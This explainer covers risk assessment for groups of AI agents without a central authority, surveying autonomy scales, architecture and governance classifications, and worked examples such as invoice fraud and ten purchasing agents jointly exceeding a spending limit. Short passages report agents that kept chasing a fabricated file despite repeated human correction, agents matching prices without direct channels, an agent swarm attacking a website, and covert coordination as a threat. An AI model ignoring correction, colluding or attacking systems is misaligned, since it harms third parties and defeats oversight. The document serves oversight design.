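# Risk assessment for decentralized AI agent systems

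## Agents, groups of agents and what a risk assessment does

Risk assessment for decentralized AI agent systems means estimating what harm a group of AI agents could do, and what would reduce it, when no agent, program or person has the final say over the whole group. It applies an old method, from fields such as engineering and finance, to a new kind of group. Most of what is known about these groups dates from 2025 and 2026, and a good part of it comes from the companies that build them.

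### Agents and the links between them

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a model answering a single prompt. The model plans the next part of the task. A program called the harness turns the plan into an action, such as a computer command or a payment order, then turns the result into text for the model to read before it plans again. The harness can also pause the loop until a person approves the next action. Because the second plan depends on the result of the first action, an agent's instructions alone do not determine what it will do. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose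 behalf it acts.

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect one another's knowledge or actions. A hundred running copies of one agent count as a hundred agents because each has its own record of the task so far.

Messages are the most obvious link between agents, but shared files can also connect them. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), describes an experiment in which one agent made up a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts, and the other agents took the file as evidence that the list had once existed. They put all their effort into recovering it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Markets can link agents that exchange neither messages nor files. In a pricing game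 in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs each tried to maximise their own profit. Even after the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

Software companies have been writing common formats for agents with different owners. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives an agent a standard way to reach tools and data, including those that another organisation runs. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other, learn what each can do and pass tasks to one another. *12 Agents, and Half of Them Don't Talk to Each Other*, by the agent software vendor Scout OS, lists both among four competing standards.

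### Orchestrators and arbiters

An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. An arbiter is any component or party whose decision binds every agent in the system, whether it settles disputes, approves results or halts work. One program can do both jobs, but a system can have either without the other.

Anthropic ran an experiment with an arbiter and no orchestrator. It gave 45 agents a machine each, a shared forum and the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Nobody told any agent where to look. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent, the arbiter, then decided whether each reported flaw was new and real.

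A hypothetical company illustrates the opposite case. Its orchestrator assigns one agent to read invoices from suppliers' agents and another to pay them. The orchestrator controls the company's agents but not the suppliers', so if a supplier's agent keeps sending a bill that the company's agent has recorded as paid, nothing in the system can settle the dispute, and staff at the two firms have to. A mesh is a multi-agent system whose agents deal with each other directly, with no arbiter over the whole system.

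### The steps of a risk assessment

The same company can serve as an example of an assessment, with made-up figures. The assessor first sets the scope by deciding which agents, tools, data and people belong to the system, what the system is for, and how much loss the company will accept. Suppose the scope includes the orchestrator, the two invoice agents and the company's bank account, but excludes the suppliers' agents.

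Next the assessor looks for hazards, the ways the system could do harm. For example, a fraudster could send an invoice with a false bank account, and the reading agent could pass it on to the paying agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure like this from the conditions that make it more likely, which they call risk factors. The obvious risk factor here is an agent that reads documents from strangers, which a company can have for years without the failure occurring.

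Each hazard then needs a likelihood and a severity. Say 20 forged invoices arrive in a month, and in tests the reading agent lets one forgery in ten through. The company should expect two wrong payments a month. If the average one costs $3,000, the expected loss is

20 × 0.1 × $3,000 = $6,000 a month.

An average of this kind can be the same for many small losses as for a single ruinous one, so a careful assessor also records the worst plausible case. When assessors have no figures, they use grades such as "unlikely" and "severe" instead.

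The choice of controls comes after that. Reid and colleagues sort controls by where they act. A prevention control stops the failure before it starts. For example, a checking agent compares every bank account with the supplier's records before the money leaves. A recovery control limits the damage once a failure is under way, as when the bank holds each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it. Both kinds need what Reid and colleagues call foundational controls, such as a reliable log of which agent sent what. Assurance activities test whether the other controls work. For example, the company could plant its own forged invoices.

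Some risk always remains, and someone has to judge whether it is acceptable. If the checking agent misses one false account in ten, the expected loss falls to $600 a month. The company can accept that, pay for more controls, or leave the agents switched off. Reid and colleagues don't say which to choose because, they argue, the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments.

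After launch comes monitoring. Models, suppliers and fraudsters all change, and when the monthly figures drift the assessor goes back to the earlier steps.

### Who carries out the assessment

Three kinds of party carry out risk assessments. One is model developers, who test their models before other companies build on them. Some of these tests now involve groups of agents. For example, Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based game and measured how much of their code made it into the shared project. Model developers also assess the systems they run themselves.

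The organisation that deploys the agents knows how they are used and bears much of the loss, so it is responsible for most of the six steps. In 2025, deployers assessed their agents mostly by having people check the output. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners with 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 31 who answered the question on evaluation, 74 percent relied on human checks. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. Technical performance was the top development priority for 38 percent of practitioners, and governance was the top priority for 3 percent.

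Large firms now report more formal practices. In September 2026 the accounting firm KPMG found that 70 percent of the US organisations it surveyed monitor performance on real-time dashboards, and that 49 percent have defined high-risk situations where they forbid autonomous decisions. It also found that 73 percent of leaders are confident they can manage AI risk at scale, though their confidence is weak evidence about the risk itself.

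Regulators mostly influence the deployer from outside. Rules in some sectors, including financial services, already limit what a company will let an agent do with customers. Government bodies also publish guidance, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Australian Signals Directorate did in 2026. Reid and colleagues recommend both documents, but as guidance on single agents.

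### How common decentralized systems are

Coordinated groups of agents were uncommon inside companies by mid-2026. Reid and colleagues asked people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups what they were running, and concluded that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Companies had several agents but seldom connected them. The main exception was in programming, where a coding agent acts as an orchestrator, starting worker agents and delegating part of the job to each. Some customer-service systems had one agent route a query to a specialist agent, usually as a single hand-off with only one agent active at a time. Reid and colleagues present these findings only as a snapshot from a small group, and their acknowledgements thank ten people for consultation on industry practice.

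Later surveys show adoption rising but disagree widely on its level. KPMG's September figure for multi-agent systems is 25 percent of organisations, up from 6 percent in the two previous quarters. KPMG sometimes describes these organisations as "developing or deploying" such systems and sometimes says they "have deployed" them, so it is safer to assume only the former. The firm also tracks "orchestrating" several agents across workflows. In the first quarter, KPMG (2026) listed the two answers separately, at 6 percent for developing and 9 percent for orchestrating. By June, orchestrating had doubled to 18 percent, according to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), which drew on 204 leaders of US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) gave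 27 percent for orchestrating across 20 countries in early 2026, three times the US figure for the same quarter. This gap suggests that executives in different samples understand the question differently. The rise within the US series is more reliable than any single level.

It probably also describes only big companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found in McKinsey's survey that 40 percent of respondents at large organisations were scaling agents of any kind, up from 27 percent a year before, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent.

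None of these percentages separates systems with an arbiter from systems without one. Studies of how companies build agents suggest that most systems have one, or something close to it. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 conference talks given by practitioners from September 2024 to September 2025. Many of the systems described relied on a supervising agent that allocates tasks and validates the results, and the largest deployments ran on a central control layer that enforces policy across all the agents. Some speakers described looser "swarm" arrangements. In 16 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, and 92.5 percent of the systems in their survey served human users instead of other software. Both studies use evidence that predates the models of 2026.

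Those models changed what a large team can do. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). By OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and reached their result about 88 hours after the first one started. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) was struck by how little organising OpenAI did. It set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups, changed direction once and had its Codex software carry the best ideas from group to group. The agents shared ideas within each group on their own, and Mollick sees the same self-organisation in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the website Hugging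 Face.

Anthropic's large run was more structured. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents had needed 11 days, a purpose-built platform and a researcher to direct it. The new team had one lead agent and 999 helpers, a shared database in which agents claimed tasks and left notes, and a grader that checked each proof submitted to the common store. Each agent worked in a sealed-off machine without internet access, and a separate program checked every command before it ran. The team therefore had an orchestrator and two arbiters, each with a limited role. The grader controlled which proofs were accepted, and the command checker controlled which actions went ahead.

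Each of these teams, however loosely it worked internally, had a single company behind it that set the task and supplied the machines. A mesh in the strict sense is more likely to form when agents happen to meet than because someone designs one. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' personal agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer-service systems. Mollick's own agent, Meta's Muse, detected that an airline credit was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline to request an extension. If an agent answers for the airline, two agents with different principals are negotiating, even if neither principal planned a multi-agent system. The adoption figures do not count such meetings, which could already be numerous.

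### Five assumptions

The invoice calculation was simple because it relied on several assumptions, including that the suppliers' agents could safely be left out of the scope and that the checking agent's misses were independent of the reading agent's. Current oversight and evaluation of agents rely on five assumptions like these.

1. A multi-agent system has a boundary, and someone owns and answers for everything inside it.
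2. If each agent passes its own tests, the group will behave acceptably as well.
3. Errors pass through a central check, which catches them before they do harm.
4. Agents fail independently, so that a mistake by one makes the same mistake by another no likelier.
5. Someone can see the whole system and can stop it.

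## How existing scales grade an agent's autonomy

An assessor deciding how closely people must watch an agent usually starts with its autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person's involvement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces autonomy scales to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best-known descendant is J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers' standard for driving automation, which has six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to stay engaged and watch the road. Regulators, manufacturers and insurers all use the same levels, so they all know what the driver should be doing at Level 2.

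Most scales for AI agents follow the model of a car with one driver and grade one agent by what one user still has to do.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". They name their five levels after the user's role at each. To compare the levels, they imagine a user at each one asking the same agent, with the same model and tools, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

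At L1 the user is an operator. The user breaks the question into parts and decides what to do next, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report at the click of a button or completes a line of code. The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion. The user also makes judgements of preference, such as which data source to trust.

At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. For example, the agent might read reports while the user analyses the data. When the agent runs into a paywall, it tells the user, who decides what to do. The user can rewrite anything the agent produces and take over its work at any moment, so both need a shared view of progress.

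At L3, the user becomes a consultant. The agent plans and carries out most of the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which part of the literature to examine more closely. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may not be able to take over the work. A good L3 agent therefore has to ask at the right times, and ask for things this particular user can tell it.

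At L4, where the user is an approver, the agent shows its plan without waiting for comments. It consults the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can list in advance the actions that need approval. Feng and colleagues point out that users may start approving requests without reading them, and that an agent may not recognise that an action is consequential.

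The user of an L5 agent is an observer who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but has no other control. The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles by itself. Feng and colleagues suggest that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as a sealed-off environment where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

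### Autonomy and capability

Because the same imagined agent can work at all five levels, its capability does not determine its level, and the developer has to choose one. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only operate a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency but less autonomy.

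An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), grades AI systems by performance and generality, and adds a separate scale of six autonomy levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but people may still prefer a lower one, for example to teach a skill or to limit risk. The top three levels may only work well if the system can judge when to ask a person for help. On this view, capability limits how much autonomy a system can have, and designers and users choose a level within that limit. This seems closer to the truth than treating autonomy as fully independent of capability, but the limit also depends on the task, because a weak agent can safely run alone if its task is simple enough, as Feng and colleagues point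 out.

Usage data support separating autonomy from capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, whereas one would expect a jump with each new model if capability alone set autonomy. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, which suggests that many had switched from approving actions to watching for trouble.

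So the same product can run at different levels for different people. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine autonomy in practice. This complicates a proposal by Feng and colleagues for a certificate in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. A user who turns on automatic approval raises the level without changing the model or the tools, so the certificate would have to cover every setting a user can change.

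The proposed test for these certificates also mixes autonomy with capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If its score reaches a threshold *T*, it counts as L5. If not, a standby user gives approvals, as at L4, then advice, as at L3, and so on until the agent reaches *T*. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the definition concerns how much user involvement its developer built in. An agent built to run alone will fail the first round if it performs poorly, and raising *T* can lower its level even though its design hasn't changed.

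OpenAI's five stages measure capability almost exclusively. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), citing a Bloomberg report on an internal document, lists them as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. OpenAI presented the stages to its staff in July 2024 as a way to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Fortune (2024). Systems at the third stage can act for a user for "several days", Quartz reported, but the definitions don't specify who should monitor them during that time. The last stage, AI that can do the work of an organization, could describe a single very capable system as well as a group of agents.

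### Levels in public and industry guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) adapts the user roles into four levels of human involvement in its public guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). At the lowest level of autonomy, a person reviews and approves every action. At the next, the person and agent work together, and the person approves significant steps. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as "making a payment above a predefined amount". At the highest, it needs no approval, though people may audit its actions afterwards. IMDA treats autonomy mainly as affecting how likely harm is, because a more autonomous agent is less predictable. The scope of the agent's actions and whether they are reversible affect how severe the harm is.

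One of IMDA's case studies shows why a single agent may need several levels of autonomy. Dayos, an enterprise software company, scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

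The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has proposed a scale explicitly modelled on the driving levels. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, by its chief executive (Reavis, 2026), defines six levels by what a person approves. At Level 0 the AI can only inform people. People approve each action at Level 1 and a whole plan at Level 2. At Level 3 they set boundaries within which the agent decides for itself, and at Level 4 they mostly watch for anomalies. Higher levels also need sign-off from more senior people, from the business owner at Level 1 to an executive at Level 4. Reavis suggests reviewing Level 4 systems every week instead of every year. He presents the proposal as a starting point for discussion and asks whether three levels might work as well.

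Among consultancies, Gartner (2026) has the plainest scale: observe, advise, act with approval and act autonomously. The third level requires explicit approval for every action, and Gartner warns that these approvals lose their value when reviewers are tired or rushed. At the fourth level, people review exceptions, logs and aggregated outcomes, and circuit breakers halt an agent when it crosses a threshold.

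These scales use some of the same terms for different things. Morris and colleagues' "consultant" is an AI that a person calls on, while Feng and colleagues' is a person whom the agent consults. The top levels differ even more. Feng and colleagues place two existing research systems at L5, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such taxonomies, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Reavis reserves Level 5 for AI that sets its own goals, and considers such AI unfit for business use today. Morris and colleagues' Level 5 AI consults people when appropriate, whereas an L5 agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme has no means of doing so. An assessor who finds "Level 5" in a supplier's document should check which scale the supplier used.

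### Which scales mention other agents

A few classifications do cover groups of agents. KPMG's *AI governance for the agentic AI era* (2025) sorts agents into taskers, automators, collaborators and orchestrators by the complexity of their goals, planning and coordination, with orchestrators working in "multi-agent ecosystems". Bain & Company's four levels, which *Agentic AI Framework* (2026) reproduces, end with "constellations", where any agent can deal with any other. Both classifications describe how complicated a system is, but a company could run a very complicated system under close supervision or none.

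*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy levels A0 to A4 for a governance scheme called TGP. At the highest level, an agent may delegate limited authority to subordinates. The scale covers agents in a chain of command but not agents that interact as equals.

| Scale | Levels | What the levels measure | What the overseer must do | Other agents |
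|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | 6 | Division of driving between driver and car | Watch the road at Level 2 | No |
| Feng and colleagues | 5 | User involvement by design | Direct the work at L1; read logs and hold an off switch at L5 | Yes, as possible users |
| Morris and colleagues | 6 | Roles of one person and one AI | Control the task at Level 1; give guidance at Level 4 | No |
| OpenAI's stages | 5 | Capability | Not specified | Not explicitly |
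| Anthropic | Scores of 1–10 | Apparent independence of each action | Be in a position to intervene | Not in the scores |
| IMDA | 4 | Human involvement | Approve every action at the lowest level; audit afterwards at the highest | As a separate risk |
| Reavis | 6 | What people approve | Approve actions, then plans, then boundaries; monitor at Level 4 | No |
| Gartner | 4 | Freedom to act | Approve every action at Level 3; review exceptions and totals at Level 4 | No |
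| TGP | 5 | Independence, apart from permission | Approve consequential actions at A2; set limits at A3 | Yes, as subordinates |
| KPMG | 4 types | Complexity and coordination | Depends on a separate risk assessment | Yes, in the top type |
| Bain & Company | 4 | Complexity of the system | Supervise agents at Level 3; nothing stated at Level 4 | Yes, at Level 4 |

Feng and colleagues' scale is the exception among the scales of user involvement because its "user" can be another agent. In their example, a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, which passes it to a specialist medical agent. The chatbot is then the medical agent's user. This makes the scale more general, but assessors can infer less about human oversight from an agent's level. An L4 agent asks its user before consequential actions, and if that user is an L5 agent, a person may never see the request.

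They also expect a mixture of levels, or a team of L2 agents, to work better than a team entirely at L1 or L5. Agents that all work at L1 would wait for one another to assign tasks, and a team entirely at L5 might communicate too little for people to steer or audit it. This is reasonable design advice, but it still grades each agent separately and gives no way to work out a level for the team.

IMDA's scale has four levels of human involvement, which stay the same however many agents there are. IMDA addresses groups of agents separately, listing a system's complexity as a risk factor and warning that several agents together can behave in ways that tests of each one would not predict.

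### Ten purchasing agents

An example shows what such a scale can miss. A company has ten purchasing agents, one for each of its sites. Each may place orders of up to $1,000 and must ask a manager about anything larger. (Reavis uses the same figure to illustrate a Level 3 boundary.) A trade website reports that a filter which every site needs will soon run short. All ten agents read the report, and over the next week each places six orders of $900:

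10 × 6 × $900 = $54,000.

The company has now bought $54,000 worth of filters without anyone's approval. No agent broke its rule or hid anything. A single $54,000 order from one agent would have gone to a manager.

Each agent fits L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, Level 3 on Reavis's and A3 in TGP. On IMDA's scale, it fits the level where the agent operates and a human approves. All these grades are correct, and they would be the same if the company had only one such agent.

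Even a single agent can split a large purchase into small ones. A weekly cap on each agent would deal with that, but if the cap is $6,000, all ten agents stay below it at $5,400 each. With a cap of *C* each, *n* agents can spend up to *nC* without approval. To limit ten agents to $10,000 a week in total, the company would have to cap each one at $1,000. A site that needed $1,200 of supplies in an otherwise quiet week would then have to wait for a manager's approval. The company would also need to lower the cap whenever it added an agent.

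Measuring autonomy in use might not reveal the problem either. Anthropic scored almost a million individual actions by outside companies' agents for risk and autonomy, but it had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session, so it could not see how actions added up. Sixty filter orders would probably look like sixty small purchases. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, where it uses the length of a turn to measure autonomy. But work finishes sooner when an agent shares it among subagents, so a growing team could do more without supervision while its measured autonomy fell.

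### Grading the group as a whole

A defender of the scales could reply that the assessor should have graded the ten agents together. Feng and colleagues' definitions allow this because they count a software system with several AI models as an agent, so the ten purchasers can be one agent with the company as its user. The company spent $54,000 with no person involved, so its role is closer to the observer of L5 than the approver of L4. The group therefore gets a higher level than any of its members, which is a sensible warning.

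The reply is right, but grading the group requires information and machinery that grading ten agents separately does not. Somebody needs a current list of the agents, including any that other agents have started. The group also needs a single user, because if ten site managers each supervise one agent, nobody approves the $54,000 as a whole.

Gartner's fourth level includes a review of aggregated outcomes, which would catch the combined filter orders if it covered all ten agents, though perhaps only after the company had paid. Reavis argues that software should enforce an agent's boundaries, since a written policy cannot stop the agent from crossing them. For the ten agents, that could mean a shared ledger that checks every order before it goes out. With a joint limit of $10,000, the ledger would pass the first eleven orders, worth $9,900 in total, and send the twelfth to a manager.

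The assessor would also have to test the agents as a group. Feng and colleagues' test could work here, with all ten agents running at once and one standby user. A simpler option is to inspect the code. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the code that coordinates an AI system for its impact and oversight. They tried this on AutoGen, a framework for building applications out of several agents. An inspector could look for a joint spending limit in the coordinating code without running the agents. Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how users and agents interact, so an inspection can only be a first step. It also requires the agents to have some shared code.

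Money is easy to assess across several agents because the amounts can be added up, but conflicts between agents are harder to assess. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Each could stay within its own autonomy level while the company fails to pay refunds it promised. A running total would not show this, so the assessor would have to know how each agent affects the other's work.

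One company can arrange all of this for its own agents. This adds an arbiter, because purchasers cannot override a rejection by the ledger. Ten agents belonging to ten different companies would have no common ledger or user. Even if each company were content with its own $5,400 order, the supplier could still run out of filters.

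## How agent systems are classified, and what "decentralized" means

Autonomy levels don't show whether a group of agents has a common owner. Classifications of architecture, which describe how the agents in a system fit together, are more useful for this. Several include a type that is called "decentralized" or has no central control, but in most of these types one organisation still has authority over every agent.

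### Topology and orchestration

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give the most exact definition. An agent system has four parts:

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

A is the set of agents and E is the environment they share. C is the topology, meaning the pairs of agents that can send each other messages. Ω is the orchestration policy. It covers how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether an orchestrator can override them, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the work stops.

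In this notation, an agent's loop consists of a decision function, π, which the language model carries out, and the environment's response:

action = π(history), then observation = E(action)

Each agent's history is its own record of the task so far, but all the agents share one E. One agent can therefore change what another observes even if C doesn't link them, as when the ten purchasing agents draw on one supplier's stock.

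Kim and colleagues use the definition to compare five architectures:

- A single-agent system has one agent and no messages between agents.
- In an independent system, several agents work in parallel and send their outputs to an aggregator, but not to each other.
- In a centralized system, an orchestrator exchanges messages with each agent, and the agents have no direct links.
- In a decentralized system, every agent can message every other. They debate over several rounds until they reach a consensus.
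- A hybrid system has an orchestrator and some direct links between the agents.

An independent or centralized system has *n* links if it has *n* agents besides the aggregator or orchestrator, while a decentralized system of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For 50 agents, that is 50 links compared with 1,225, so anyone overseeing the decentralized system has far more conversations to follow.

The decentralized system has no orchestrator, but it isn't a mesh. The researchers chose the models, prompts, tools and computing budget for every agent, required the agents to reach a consensus, and could end any run. The definition doesn't mention ownership because every system in the experiments had the same owner.

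A central component does not always have authority. The aggregator in the independent system receives every answer but only joins them together, without comparing them or taking a vote. The debating agents have no central component, yet they do more checking than this aggregator does. Even in a centralized system, the orchestrator's power to override the other agents is a setting in Ω that a designer could leave off. Kim and colleagues found that errors tend to spread further without central verification, but a central component provides this protection only if it checks the other agents' work.

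### Decentralized systems with one owner

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by how their agents are linked, how they divide up goals, how often they communicate, whether they specialise and whether they remember earlier work. The four typical settings it describes include a single agent, and an orchestrator with specialised delegates.

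The third setting is the collaborative swarm, in which agents share one goal and there is "no centralised control". The agents split up the problem and combine the results themselves. For example, specialist agents in geopolitics, technology and law might produce a forecast together. The fourth setting is the distributed autonomous task force, in which each agent has a lasting job of its own. A company might have one agent for human resources, one for finance and one for IT support. These agents start without full knowledge of the network, so they have to discover each other, and they may compete for the same resources.

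Although both of these sound like meshes, Reid and colleagues assume throughout the 2025 report that one organisation controls how every agent is set up and deployed. The agents follow common rules on access and resources and deal only with authenticated participants. If the human resources agent and the finance agent disagree about a new employee's pay, the company's management can overrule them both. It may not be obvious which manager should decide, since each department's head could side with the department's own agent.

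OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses "decentralized" in a narrower sense. It describes two patterns for multi-agent systems. In the manager pattern, a central agent calls on specialists and keeps control of the conversation. For example, when asked to translate "hello" into Spanish, French and Italian, the central agent sends a request to each of three translation agents and combines their answers.

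In the decentralized pattern, agents work as peers and hand the conversation to each other. If a customer asks when an order will arrive, the triage agent answers first and passes the conversation so far to the order agent, which takes over immediately. Only one agent has control at a time, so two agents can't, for example, issue conflicting refunds at the same moment.

The developer lists in the code which agents may receive a handoff. The whole exchange also takes place inside a "run", a loop that continues until it reaches an exit condition, such as a final answer, an error or a maximum number of turns. The program that runs this loop is very simple, but it is an arbiter because it can stop whichever agent is active. Another OpenAI document, *Orchestration and handoffs*, contrasts "specialist calls" with "ownership transfer". The second term could mislead an assessor, because the new agent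 takes over the conversation but the developer still owns both agents.

Security guidance tends to group systems by how many agents they have or where an attack occurs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to five uses of AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. The project has been called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it still covers ordinary AI systems. NIST has released a draft outline for predictive AI but lists none for multi-agent systems. The project's concept paper concerns agents "within an organization", according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. An orchestrator with three helpers and a swarm of a thousand agents would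 both count as multi-agent, and each would have one organisation in charge.

The *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), published by the software security non-profit OWASP, describes these systems as several autonomous agents coordinating on "shared or distributed goals". This description covers agents run by one company as well as agents run by many unrelated parties. Huang (2025) introduced a related method, MAESTRO, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. An assessor using MAESTRO looks for weaknesses within and between the layers of an agent's architecture. This helps the assessor find where an attacker could get in, which is a separate question from who has the authority to shut the attacker out.

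Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, list threats that they think the guide models poorly, including unsafe delegation and covert coordination between agents. An assessor can't judge the danger of unsafe delegation without knowing who is allowed to assign work, and the danger of covert coordination depends partly on who can read the agents' messages.

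### A proposal for AI without a coordinator

*A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, is the proposal closest to a mesh. It covers both the training and use of models, and treats data, computation and coordination as things that can each be decentralized.

Federated learning shows why decentralized data needs to be distinguished from decentralized coordination. It lets several hospitals train a model together while each keeps its own patient records, but a central orchestrator usually runs the process. Singh and colleagues want to remove the orchestrator. In their "coordinatorless" system, people and organisations would find partners and work with them directly, much as anyone can put up a website by following the internet's common standards.

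Singh and colleagues also warn that anonymous participants can spread misleading data without being held to account. They therefore propose a network of well-resourced "super-nodes" to enforce guardrails, and argue that the system would remain decentralized. That depends on what the super-nodes can do. Participants still decide for themselves if the super-nodes can only warn them about bad data, but super-nodes that can jointly expel a participant are an arbiter, even though no single machine is in charge.

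### Three governance tiers

In their 2026 study, Reid and colleagues classify systems by authority instead of layout. A system's governance tier is the least common authority that binds any two interacting agents in it. There are three tiers:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It sets their goals and permissions and controls the network and files through which they interact.
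- Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared framework while each governs its own agents. The framework includes contract terms, for example on liability and disputes, and technical systems such as common message formats and identity checks.
- In open environments, no framework covers all the agents. An organisation has to treat every agent it meets as potentially hostile. Some organisations may adopt common standards voluntarily, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance, but nobody can make the others join.

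A system's tier depends on the pair of agents with the least common authority, so one new link can change it. Suppose a company runs 20 agents that all interact, and it governs both agents in each of the 190 pairs. If one of them starts dealing with an unknown agent on the internet, the system includes a pair with no common authority and belongs in the open tier. The company still has full authority over its own 20 agents but none over the unknown agent.

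Reid and colleagues warn that companies can place a system in the wrong tier for this reason. A customer-service agent built to talk to people seems to be under singular governance until a customer sends an agent in their place. They also write that an organisation enters the federated or open tier by choosing to operate there. These two points are slightly at odds, because a company that opened its service portal years ago chose to deal with the public but probably not with the public's agents, and it has no sure way to tell those agents from people.

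An "organisation" in this scheme can also be a division or a team, which affects how to classify the departmental agents in the 2025 report. If the chief executive can give orders about both the finance agent and the human resources agent, they are under singular governance. If the two departments run their own affairs and are linked only by an agreement, the arrangement is closer to federated governance, although both departments belong to one company.

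The federated tier covers very different distributions of power, so calling a system federated doesn't establish whether anyone has the final say. Sometimes the participants write the rules together. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, 13 banks worked together to detect fraud by sharing patterns instead of customer data. In other cases a single firm sets the rules, as Amazon does for the retailers whose pricing software competes on its marketplace. Such a firm can act as an arbiter because it can exclude any seller. A mutual agreement might name someone to settle disputes, or it might require everyone's consent for any decision, which would leave no arbiter.

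### Five questions

Kim and colleagues' definition covers messages and the division of work, and the governance tiers cover common authority. An assessor needs both, along with some details that neither label provides. When someone describes a system as decentralized, they could be answering any of five questions:

1. Who can message whom?
2. Who assigns the work?
3. Who owns each agent and answers for what it does?
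4. Who can halt the agents?
5. Who holds the record of what they did?

The third question can have a joint answer. Many companies use an agent that runs on another firm's model and machines, and Reid and colleagues treat the company and its vendor as jointly deploying that agent. For the fourth question, it helps to distinguish between halting one agent, halting all of them, and undoing what they have already done. The record in the fifth question should include the agents' messages as well as their actions, because a list of payments doesn't show which agent suggested them.

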